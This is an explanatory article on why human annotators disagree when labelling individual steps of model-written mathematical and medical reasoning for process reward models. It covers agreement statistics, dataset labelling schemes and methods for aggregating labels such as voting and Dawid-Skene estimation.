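# Disagreement among annotators who label individual reasoning steps

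## What annotators are asked about a reasoning step

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem. Developers can train the model by rewarding right answers, but they can also reward good working, which requires judging which parts of the working are good. Often a person does this by reading the solution one reasoning step at a time (a step is one segment of the solution, usually a line or a paragraph) and giving each step a label, such as correct, incorrect or neutral. People who label the same steps often disagree, and how a developer should respond depends on why they disagree.

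Suppose a model has to find the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ and writes:

1. The last digits of 7¹, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ are 7, 9, 3 and 1.
2. So the last digits repeat in a cycle of four.
3. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same digit as 7², which is 9.

The answer and every sentence are correct, but the claim about the cycle comes without a reason, and the four digits in the line above it don't repeat. Two annotators read the step carefully and label it differently. One marks it correct after filling the gap, almost without noticing, with the reasoning that each last digit depends only on the one before it, so 7 has to follow 1 and the cycle starts again. The other marks it incorrect because it bases a general claim on four cases.

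How annotators label a true but unjustified step matters because the label becomes a reward. If many such steps are marked correct in the training data, training pushes the model towards assertions that happen to be true but come without reasons. Marking them incorrect pushes it towards spelling out its reasons.

### How a step label becomes a reward

Annotators cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers use their step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. The older outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk on work at OpenAI, showed the difference with the equation x² = 4. A solution that reaches the right value of x through faulty steps gets a thumbs up when judged by its outcome, while step labels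 identify the faulty steps.

The training itself is simple. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took a version of GPT-4 and trained it to predict, at the end of each step, which label a human had given. If the steps are s₁, s₂, s₃ and the human labels are y₁, y₂, y₃, training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(y₁ | s₁) + log p(y₂ | s₁, s₂) + log p(y₃ | s₁, s₂, s₃)

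The formula leaves out the problem, which the model also sees. The score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A PRM trained on lenient annotators' labels might assign the three steps in the 7²⁰²⁶ example probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95, for a score of 0.88. One trained on stricter annotators' labels might assign the cycle step 0.60, which would reduce the score to 0.56, so a single disputed step can move a solution far down a ranking.

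Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to pick the best of many finished solutions. In an earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues also used PRM scores to train the model that writes the solutions. In one set-up, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the program kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the model then trained on the solutions built this way. The annotators' judgments therefore determined, through the PRM, which steps the model learned to write.

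### Four versions of the question

Annotators answered a different form of the question "Is this step correct?" for each of four well-known datasets. Two of the datasets supply training labels. The other two are benchmarks, which developers use to test whether a PRM or another automatic checker finds the errors that people found.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one, in solutions to grade-school word problems. A step counted as a major mistake if its information was wrong or if it had to be undone before anyone could reach the correct solution. Steps before the first major mistake were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect, so annotations of 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. Under this definition, a true statement given without its reason is not a major mistake, because it doesn't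 need to be undone. Disputes about presentation still arose. In one solution with a right answer, an annotator marked a blank line as the first mistake, while Uesato and colleagues would have passed the solution.

For PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on solutions to competition-style problems, Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to mark each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They describe the third label, neutral, in two ways. In the body of the paper, it marks ambiguity, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the summary of the labelling instructions, it marks a step that is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. The instructions also required steps to be easy to check, generally within about 30 seconds. Labelers who needed pencil and paper to check a step were to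 reject it as badly explained, even if it was true.

Labelers produced PRM800K in two phases. In the first, which yielded about 5% of the labels, they judged several alternative next steps at each point. In the second, they went through finished solutions and stopped at the first step they labeled negative, so most wrong solutions in the dataset have no labels after that step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to allow a clean comparison with outcome labels. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that a mistake exists, and step labels add only its location.

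*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at Alibaba, also uses first-error labels. Experts identified the first wrong step in each solution or said that there was none. Errors could be mathematical, logical or conceptual, or they could be errors of completeness, such as leaving out a justification that the solution needs in order to be valid. The list was open-ended, and the experts were to use their own judgment for errors outside it. Zheng and colleagues left out steps after the first error because the correctness of those steps is debatable. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 when it should find x = 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but use the wrong number.

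*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Salesforce AI Research, counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. Its annotators labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to Olympiad-level problems. In an example from their instructions, one step says 1 + 1 = 3 and a later step adds 5 to get 8. The later step is incorrect even though its addition is right. The instructions also covered omissions, because a missing case has no line of its own to mark. If the overall proof skipped a case, annotators marked the proof's last step as wrong. If the derivation of an intermediate result skipped one, they marked the step that stated the result and everything that depended on it.

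| Dataset | What annotators mark | Steps after the first error | What annotators see | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | The first "major mistake", if any | Automatically incorrect | Reference solution | 21 of 91 candidates, admitted by a qualification test |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Each step: positive, negative or neutral | No labels in phase 2 | Final answer only | Labelers who passed a 30-question screening, among them mathematics and physics PhD students |
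| ProcessBench, 2024 | The earliest error, or none | No labels | Reference solution and answer | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics, after an examination and a tutorial |
| Hard2Verify, 2025 | Each step: correct or incorrect | Incorrect if derived from the error | Official solution | 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field |

All four groups worked with some kind of answer in front of them, and choosing what to show involved a trade-off. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid tying labelers to one path, but showed the final answer because it could clear up a labeler's own misunderstanding. Uesato and colleagues found some evidence for the concern about reference solutions when they at first also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step. The corrections sometimes stayed too close to the reference solution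 even when the model was following a different, valid approach. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that experts hesitated over their labels when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and that a reference solution made the work easier.

To qualify as annotators for Uesato and colleagues, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had already agreed. PRM800K labelers had to match the researchers' gold labels, which the project treated as correct, at least 75% of the time. Agreement measured afterwards was therefore among people who had already shown that they tended to judge solutions as the researchers did.

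Someone also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues found that paragraph breaks in model solutions were too uneven to use, so they had another language model divide the text again. In the solution about 7²⁰²⁶, the claim about the cycle is its own step, so it is easy to see that no reason is given for it. If that claim were combined with the sentence about remainders, an annotator would be judging a mostly well-argued paragraph and could more easily miss the gap.

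Under the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, that claim contains no major mistake. A PRM800K labeler would probably mark it positive, since it is true, quick to check and moves the solution forward, though one who thought the leap unreasonable could mark it negative. Under ProcessBench, the label depends on whether the solution needs the missing reason. A Hard2Verify annotator could accept the claim because it is deducible from earlier steps, as the rules require, or reject it under the rule against unfounded leaps. If the leap is unfounded, the final step is also incorrect, even though its answer is right.

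### Correctness, acceptability and usefulness

Much of the difference between the schemes comes from conflating properties, even though a step can have one without another. A step is correct if what it states is true and follows from what came before. It is acceptable if it is a justified, reasonable or proper way to proceed, which people can dispute even when the step is true. It is useful if it makes the solution more likely to reach the right answer.

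A step can be correct without being useful, such as the opening line of one PRM800K solution, which restates what the problem asks for and received a neutral label. The PRM800K instructions also allow full marks for an approach that a smart person might reasonably try, even if it turns out to be the wrong direction. Some wrong steps still help the solution. Uesato and colleagues print a solution about a man, Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice on every outing. In one step, the model writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". The sentence makes no sense, but 6 is the number the solution needs, and the final answer is right.

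Correctness is hard to separate from acceptability because a step can be correct but leave out its justification. In PRM800K, a step has to convince a reader quickly, and labelers should reject it if they have to work out the argument on paper. In Hard2Verify, when a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check whether it does. Pandit and colleagues report that a solution took 90 minutes to grade on average, and they let annotators use the internet, mathematical software and language models. A terse but sound step could therefore fail in PRM800K and pass in Hard2Verify without any annotator making a mistake.

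A step's usefulness can be measured without annotators. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a 2026 paper on training PRMs, names three common sources of step labels: human annotation, automated judging and estimates from rollouts, which are continuations that a model writes from a given step onwards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the rollout method, in which the label is the share of N continuations that reach the reference answer. If eight continuations start from the claim about the cycle and all eight end in 9, the step gets a perfect score even though the reason for the claim is missing. *StepWiser* (2025) also tries a variant that rewards the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. This is closer to measuring what a step contributed, but it still measures usefulness.

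Usefulness and correctness can diverge widely on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with right final answers contained an error, as judged by their experts. The share was 3.5% on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set, drawn from Olympiad-level mathematics. The solutions came from models of 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are dated, but they show that a right answer can be weak evidence for the steps behind it. Some of those errors may well have been missing justifications, in which case part of the gap is between usefulness and acceptability rather than correctness.

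Some newer schemes rate a step's properties separately before assigning a label. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), an AI judge rates a step's validity and its local progress. A step is positive only if it has at most a minor issue and makes substantial progress. The label "neutral" has also taken on other meanings. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), a neutral step is relevant but has minor flaws or gaps, whereas under the PRM800K instructions a neutral step must have nothing wrong with it. Pooling the two sets of labels would mix steps that make no progress with slightly faulty ones.

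A verdict alone does not show which property of the step the annotator was judging. Some annotation designs collect more than a verdict. For *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of whether reasoning stays faithful to a source text, annotators who mark a step unfaithful also choose an error category, write an explanation and rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

### Measuring agreement

Most datasets include little besides the labels, so researchers start with observed agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This measure is easy to understand, but it overstates annotators' consistency whenever one label is much more common than the other. Two people who mark nearly every step correct will agree most of the time, even if they disagree on the difficult ones.

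Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, if each annotator handed out labels at random but in their usual proportions. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

Two annotators label the same 100 steps, and each marks 90 correct and 10 incorrect. They both mark 84 steps correct and 4 incorrect, and they disagree on the other 12. Their observed agreement is 0.88, which seems high. By chance, both would mark a step correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and incorrect with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. This low value reflects real disagreement about which steps are incorrect, since at least one annotator marked 16 steps incorrect but both did so for only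 4. If each had marked half the steps correct, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

The form of the question also affects these numbers. Suppose one annotator places the first mistake in a ten-step solution at step 4 and another places it at step 5. As first-error labels, the two verdicts disagree. If each verdict is instead converted into a label for every step, as Uesato and colleagues do, the annotators differ only on step 4 and agree on the other nine. Chance agreement also tends to be low when annotators choose among many positions, which brings kappa close to observed agreement. An agreement figure for one scheme is therefore a poor guide to what another scheme would have produced.

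Neither measure explains why annotators disagree. There are three main explanations, and any of them could apply to the two annotators of the 7²⁰²⁶ solution. The first is annotator error. One of them may have misread the step, lacked the mathematics or been careless, and would change the label on a second look. The second is an unclear question. The instructions may not have said whether a missing reason makes a step incorrect, so the two annotators answered different questions. The third is a difference in standards. Both may have understood the question and checked the step properly, but disagree about how much a solution has to explain.

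## How often annotators agree

Mathematicians who graded the same proofs written by language models agreed 94% of the time on whether a proof reached the right result, but gave it the same overall score only 56% of the time. How often people agree about machine-written reasoning depends on what they are asked to judge, how difficult the problems are and how common errors are. Researchers also often remove annotators or solutions before measuring agreement.

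### Solutions with right and wrong answers

Uesato and colleagues measured agreement twice, with very different results. In one measurement, they collected labels from two annotators for 20% of the problems in their training data. The two annotators gave the same first-error label 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Because there were so many steps to choose from, chance agreement would have been only about 6%. The 92% is slightly inflated because Uesato and colleagues had already removed four annotators whose agreement with others was below 75%, and they measured agreement on the same solutions they had used to identify those four. They expected the bias to be small because annotators tended to fall into two groups, one with high agreement and one with low.

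For the second measurement, two annotators judged whether a solution contained any error at all, this time using 200 solutions from each of ten models, all with correct final answers. Observed agreement was 87%, not much lower than before, but kappa was only 0.34.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the solutions being labelled. When the final answer is wrong, there is often one fairly clear mistake, and the training problems were ones that the model usually got wrong. When the answer is right, it can be hard to tell whether a step is wrong. In one of their examples, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each. The model multiplies 60 by 0.1000000000000002, gets 6.00000000000001 and then writes 6. An annotator marked this as a mistake, but another could plausibly have accepted it.

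A kappa of 0.34 means more when it is turned back into counts. The agreement expected by chance must have been

p_e = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.80

If both annotators flag the same share q of solutions as containing an error, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.80 gives a q of about 0.11, so each annotator flags about 11% of the solutions. They disagree on 13%, so each flags about 6.5% alone and both flag about 4.5%. When one annotator finds an error in a solution, the other finds one too only about 4 times in 10.

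Uesato and colleagues do not give this calculation, which assumes that the two annotators flag equally often, but their results allow a rough check. For each model, they report a range of error rates. The lower end counts only solutions that both annotators flagged, and the upper end counts solutions that either flagged. Across the ten models, the two ends average 2.4% and 13.6%. A single annotator therefore flagged about 8% of solutions on average, and the other confirmed about 3 in 10 of those flags, which is slightly worse agreement than the calculation gives.

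For the model with the lowest error rate, 3.4%, the range is 0 to 6.8%, and the two annotators flagged none of the same solutions. The models date from 2022 and their scores are outdated, but the difference between two models' error rates can still be much smaller than the annotators' disagreement about each rate.

### Harder problems

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts. If the three did not all choose the same first-error label, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three labels matched. The table shows how often the first three experts were unanimous on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

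| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad level) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These rates overstate agreement across all the annotated solutions, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five experts gave the same label. The first three experts can't have been unanimous on any of those. When the table is weighted by the number of solutions in each cell, the first three were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions kept, which is about 46% of all solutions. Zheng and colleagues don't report this estimate. It is calculated from their published counts and an approximate discard rate, but even if they had discarded only 25%, the result would still be just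 under half.

The experts also disagreed about some of the labels that were kept. Among solutions with an error, 26.6% of those from Omni-MATH and 12.1% of those from GSM8K needed all five experts, which means that two of the five had chosen a different label from the final one. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at Olympiad level, the experts agreed on "no error" for a solution whose final answer did not match the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions as well.

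The two columns of the table measure different kinds of agreement. Experts agree that a solution is sound if they all find nothing wrong with it, but to agree on a flawed solution they must all notice the error and place it at the same step. Suppose that three experts, working independently, each notice the error in 95% of flawed solutions and place 85% of the errors they notice at the expected step. All three will notice the error in 86% of solutions, but they will all place it at the expected step in only 53%, which is about the rate on OlympiadBench. The agreement rate can therefore be low even when experts usually agree that a solution is wrong. The published percentages do not separate disagreements about whether there was an error from disagreements only about where it was.

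Longer solutions also give annotators more steps to choose from when locating an error. The flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, which may explain some of the decline down the first column. Length is less likely to explain the second column, where unanimity falls from 95.9% to 80.1% even though the accepted label is that the solution has no error to locate. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics and a reference solution agreed less often that a solution was correct when the problem was harder.

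### Planted errors in medical reasoning

Steps in mathematics are more often plainly true or false than steps in medicine, so mathematics might seem easier to label. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Alibaba, measured agreement among physicians. The team used language models to plant errors in chains of clinical reasoning, then asked physicians to review the results. For 1,000 cases, two physicians worked independently. They agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.71% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691.

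The observed agreement is slightly lower than the 87% that Uesato and colleagues found on right-answer solutions, but the kappa is twice as high because errors were common. If both physicians flagged steps equally often, the same calculation as before implies that each marked about half of the steps as wrong. When one physician marked a step as wrong, the other agreed more than 8 times in 10, compared with about 4 in 10 for the solutions to word problems.

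This does not show that physicians agree about reasoning more than other annotators do. Both physicians saw the same list of steps that the system had proposed as wrong, and each could accept or correct it. If both accepted it, they agreed on every step in the case. Accepting a proposed answer is easy, so their labels may match partly because they saw the same list. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than those a model makes by itself.

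The benchmark's 14 types of error cover both correctness and acceptability. Physicians are unlikely to disagree that confusing milligrams with micrograms, which makes a dose wrong by a factor of 1,000, is an error. Ordering an abdominal MRI for a patient with obvious appendicitis also counts as an error because the scan is unnecessary, but deciding how much testing is too much takes clinical judgment. The agreement rate pools both kinds of error, so it could combine near-perfect agreement on doses with much weaker agreement on unnecessary tests.

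### The result of a proof and its reasoning

Graders of whole proofs have to decide whether the steps form a valid argument, even though they do not label each step. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded models' answers to research-level problems. Several people graded the answers to 43 of the questions, producing 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. Each grader gave a score from 0 to 3 and recorded eight other judgments, such as whether the proof contained incorrect logic.

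| What the grader marked | Kind of mark | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The proof reaches the right result | Achievement | 93.7% |
| The model understood the problem | Achievement | 81.5% |
| The answer makes useful progress | Achievement | 75.9% |
| The answer shows insight | Achievement | 68.9% |
| The model invented facts or results | Mistake | 74.4% |
| The model misunderstood a concept | Mistake | 74.0% |
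| The proof contains a calculation error | Mistake | 70.4% |
| The proof contains incorrect logic | Mistake | 66.7% |

The last row is closest to what a step annotator has to judge, and it shows the lowest agreement, some of which may be due to chance. If two graders answer yes or no and say yes at the same rate as each other, they will agree at least half the time by chance. Under that assumption, 66.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.33, compared with at most 0.87 for the end result.

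Disagreement about calculation errors is more surprising, since arithmetic leaves little room for judgment. Some of it may come from graders classifying the same flaw differently. If one calls it a calculation error and the other calls it incorrect logic, they disagree on two marks. Schmitt and colleagues also examined discrepancies in the scores and found that the second grader sometimes marked a valid proof as wrong because they didn't know that a result cited by the model existed. They expect this to happen less often in the main grading, where the person who wrote the question grades the answers.

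Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on the overall score as high, with the two scores within one point in about 90% of comparisons. This is a generous test on a four-point scale, because two graders who picked scores at random would pass it 62.5% of the time. The scores matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, while random scores would match 25% of the time.

A smaller study of graduate-level proofs shows how much the result can depend on the grader. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three people with long experience of grading university mathematics judged proofs of 11 graph theory problems. Five models wrote the proofs, once from the plain question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The graders had a reference solution and did not know which model wrote each proof.

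| Pair of graders | Kappa, plain question | Kappa, step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The highest and lowest kappa both come from the step-by-step proofs, and both pairs include the first grader. Nader and colleagues suggest that graders use different thresholds for partial credit. Their procedure allows this because each grader first scored a proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then independently converted the scores to passes and fails. Two graders could therefore both give a proof 0.5, but one could pass it and the other fail it.

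The samples are small, however. Eleven problems and five models give at most 55 proofs in each column, and only about a quarter of the proofs written without the extra instruction passed. At that pass rate, one more disputed proof lowers a pair's kappa by roughly 0.05. The fall from 0.77 to 0.48 for the first two graders therefore amounts to about six more disputed proofs, and much of it could be due to chance.

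In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators rated reasoning steps from word problems, common-sense questions and a puzzle about flipping coins. They judged separately whether each step was relevant, whether its arithmetic was right, whether it was consistent with earlier steps and whether it was correct overall. Agreement varied widely from one annotator to another on all four judgments, even though the instructions for arithmetic told annotators to consider only the calculation and not how the solution used it. The paper attributes this variation to people's different styles of reasoning. That is plausible for relevance, but it is harder to see how style could change whether a sum is right, and carelessness seems at least as likely there.

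### The missing figure for PRM800K

PRM800K has supplied training labels for many PRMs, yet Lightman and colleagues do not report how often its labelers agreed with each other. The closest figure comes from the admission test, which required labelers to match at least 75% of the gold labels. This threshold is weak evidence of how often labelers matched each other. Two people who each match 75% of the gold labels would agree on every step if they departed from the gold labels on the same steps and in the same way, but on only half the steps if they departed on different ones. If their departures were independent, they would agree on around 60% of steps.

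Someone could calculate the actual agreement between labelers from the released data, but nobody appears to have published that calculation. Each record has a code for the labeler, and the data mark the items that every labeler was supposed to see: 30 screening questions and, in each round of the second phase, some solutions reserved for quality control. Comparing the labelers with each other on those items, instead of with the gold labels, would give agreement for every pair.

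Even then, the result would apply to an unusual set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM at the time, because they wanted labelers to focus on mistakes the PRM was missing. Uesato and colleagues found that wrong answers usually come with a clear mistake, but these solutions were selected partly because the PRM had missed their mistakes, so agreement on them could well be lower than on an ordinary sample of wrong solutions.

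### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The agreement rates do not support comparisons between studies, such as the conclusion that physicians agree less than annotators of grade-school mathematics.

| Study | What people had to agree on | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training data | The first wrong step, or none | 92% | 0.915 |
| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | Whether a solution with a right answer has any error | 87% | 0.34 |
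| ProcessBench | The first wrong step, or none (three experts) | 48% to 96% | – |
| MedPRMBench | Whether each step is wrong | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| IMProofBench | Whether a proof contains incorrect logic | 66.7% | – |
| GTBench | Whether a proof is correct | – | 0.48 to 0.83 |

Agreement can be measured per step or per solution. If two annotators agree on each step 97% of the time, independently from step to step, they will agree on all ten steps of a solution only 74% of the time. The rate also depends on how many annotators must agree. If each of three experts independently chooses the expected label 78% of the time, a given pair will both choose it 61% of the time, and all three will choose it 47% of the time.

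Uesato and colleagues removed annotators who often disagreed, while Zheng and colleagues removed solutions on which experts could not agree. Both filters raise the reported agreement rate, by amounts that are unknown and probably different.

Both teams used problems from GSM8K, so comparing their results there shows how much these differences can add up to. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time in pairs, which would correspond to roughly 88% unanimity among three annotators if they labelled independently. On GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, the first three experts were unanimous about 81% of the time overall, even though the most disputed solutions had already been removed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts were less careful, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it, whereas Uesato and colleagues asked only for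 major mistakes. The solutions also came from different models, and the proportion of flawed ones may have differed.

That proportion has a large effect on kappa, even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. For example, two annotators working independently might each catch 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If half the solutions in a set are flawed, they will both flag about 32% of the set and both pass about 47%, so they agree on 79%, with a kappa of 0.58. If only 5% of the solutions are flawed, they agree on 89%, but kappa falls to 0.33.

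The second set closely resembles the right-answer solutions that Uesato and colleagues used, on which annotators had 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.34. Part of the drop that they attributed to subtle errors may therefore come from errors being rare. Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the imaginary annotators reach a kappa of only 0.58 even when half the solutions are flawed, whereas the real annotators reached 0.915 on the training data, where they also had to find the right step.

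## The case that disagreement is annotator error

A line of algebra either follows from the line above it or it doesn't. If one annotator marks it correct and another marks it incorrect, one of them is wrong, even if both are confident. On this view, someone has to check the line again to find out which label is right.

The argument is about correctness and is weaker for acceptability, but every labelling scheme covers correctness at least in part, and ordinary slips can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, and annotators working independently each catch 70% of the wrong steps and mistakenly flag 5% of the good ones. Two of them will agree on about 87% of steps, with a kappa of 0.37. Uesato and colleagues found almost the same figures, 87% and 0.34, for solutions with right answers, although they compared verdicts on whole solutions. The hypothetical annotators share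 one standard and every step has a definite label, so slips alone could account for agreement that low.

### Signs of carelessness

Uesato and colleagues removed four of their 21 annotators for low agreement. They inspected these annotators' disputed solutions and found that the four had typically made mistakes. The four had supplied about a fifth of the training data, and removing their work cut the number of annotated problems from 675 to 530.

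All four had passed the qualification test, but it used only four solutions and required three right answers. Someone who finds the right step only 60% of the time would pass it 48% of the time. The same person would pass a test with 30 questions and a pass mark of 75%, as in the screening for PRM800K, about 4% of the time.

Lightman and colleagues kept checking labelers after they had passed. In each of the ten rounds of the second phase, they mixed 10 to 20 quality-check problems into the ordinary work. They dropped labelers whose results slipped too far and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material. These measures make sense if the researchers expected errors, but the checks also left some room for judgment, since the researchers had marked the steps in each problem that were "reasonable to label as incorrect". The teaching material may also have passed on their preferences as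 well as corrected mistakes.

Highly qualified annotators need checking too. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues followed the first annotation of each solution with three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. The reviews added an average of 63 minutes per solution to the grading time. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs by language models, judges began receiving AI-written summaries of possible issues after several hundred proofs. They reported that the summaries helped them detect errors more accurately, which suggests they had been missing some. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly suggests that an automatic grader can detect nuances that human graders overlook.

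### Voting and adjudication

Screening removes unreliable annotators, but the rest still make mistakes. The usual remedy is to collect more than one label for the same step, which is expensive. Uesato and colleagues did this for only 20% of their training problems, so most of their training labels reflect one person's judgment. For the 162 solutions in their validation set, they collected duplicate labels throughout and settled the disagreements themselves.

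With three annotators, a project can take the majority label. The table shows how reliable the votes are if the annotators have the error rates assumed above.

| Annotators who flag the step | Share of all steps | Chance that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 0.3% |
| One | 14.1% | 13% |
| Two | 5.1% | 87% |
| Three | 3.4% | 99.7% |

The third row, for example, comes from comparing the two ways that two particular annotators could flag a step while the other passes it. The step could be wrong, with two annotators catching the error and one missing it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0147. Or the step could be good, with two annotators flagging it falsely and one passing it correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021. The first case accounts for 87% of their combined probability.

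Majority voting is much better at removing false flags than at finding errors. It cuts the share of good steps flagged from 5% to 0.7%, but raises the share of wrong steps caught only from 70% to 78%, because at least two of the three annotators often miss the same error by chance. After the vote, 2.8% of all steps still have the wrong label, compared with 7.5% when one annotator works alone.

Adjudication is cheaper because two annotators label each step and a third person decides only where they differ. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, uses this design with experts matched to problems in their own fields. In the example, 13% of steps would need a third opinion. If the adjudicator is no more accurate than the first two annotators, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, with 2.8% of labels wrong. A perfect adjudicator would reduce that to 1.1%. The remaining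 errors are on steps where the first two annotators made the same mistake, so those steps are never adjudicated.

The benefit therefore depends on what the adjudicator knows that the annotators did not. *Beyond Majority Vote*, a 2026 paper on factual errors in medical text, tries two kinds of adjudicator: medical experts, who use their professional judgment, and fact-checkers, who compare the text with authoritative publications. Both first review a section for errors themselves, so they can form a view before reading the comments from those who flagged it.

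In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that take several steps to answer, a seventh annotator relabelled every disputed response using the same procedure as the original annotators. Annotators disagreed about whether a step was sound in 22.9% of responses, and about whether the answer was correct in 0.3%. The paper notes that a response has many steps and that one disputed step was enough to trigger adjudication. Even a low rate of slips per step would therefore add up over a whole response.

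### Estimating who makes which mistakes

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Weighting them by their error rates would be better, but measuring those rates seems to require knowing the true labels, which the project is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the true labels together. They were working on patient records, in which several doctors might record different answers to the same question.

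In their model, each step has one true label that nobody observes. Write πₖ for the share of steps whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, l) for the probability that annotator j gives the label l to a step whose true label is k. If yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to step i, the probability of all the labels in the dataset is

P(y | π, θ) = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ [ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ]

The part in brackets multiplies the probability that step i has true label k by the probability of each annotator's response given that label. The sum covers all possible true labels, and the outer product covers all the steps. The aim is to find the values of π and θ that make the observed labels most probable.

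The method for finding them, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with a rough probability pᵢ(k) that each step i has the true label k, such as the share of annotators who chose k.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were counts, so that a step with an 87% chance of being wrong counts as 0.87 of a wrong step and 0.13 of a good one. Set πₖ to the average of pᵢ(k) over all steps. Set θⱼ(k, l) to the fraction of annotator j's steps of true label k, counted this way, to which j gave the label l.
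3. Use the new rates to update each step's probabilities, with pᵢ(k) proportional to πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).
4. Repeat the second and third calculations until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that one of the three annotators in the example is more careful and wrongly flags only 0.5% of good steps, while still catching 70% of errors. The probability that a step is wrong and only this annotator flags it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0063, and the probability that a step is good and only this annotator flags it is 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0041. A lone flag from this annotator therefore has about a 61% chance of marking a real error, compared with 13% for a lone flag from either of the others, so the majority is probably wrong when it disagrees with this flag. In 10,000 steps, a majority vote would discard about 104 lone flags from the careful annotator, including 63 that mark real errors.

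The model can identify the careful annotator without any true labels, because the other two agree with that annotator's flags more often than with each other's. Each less careful annotator flags 66% of the steps that the careful one flags, but only 45% of the steps that the other less careful one flags.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a similar case in which two of three annotators choose the same label, but that label has only an 11% chance of being right. The paper also shows that the model gives no weight to annotators whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and that biased annotators' labels are still informative once the model corrects for the direction of their bias. On the error view, then, disagreement is useful because the model needs it to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

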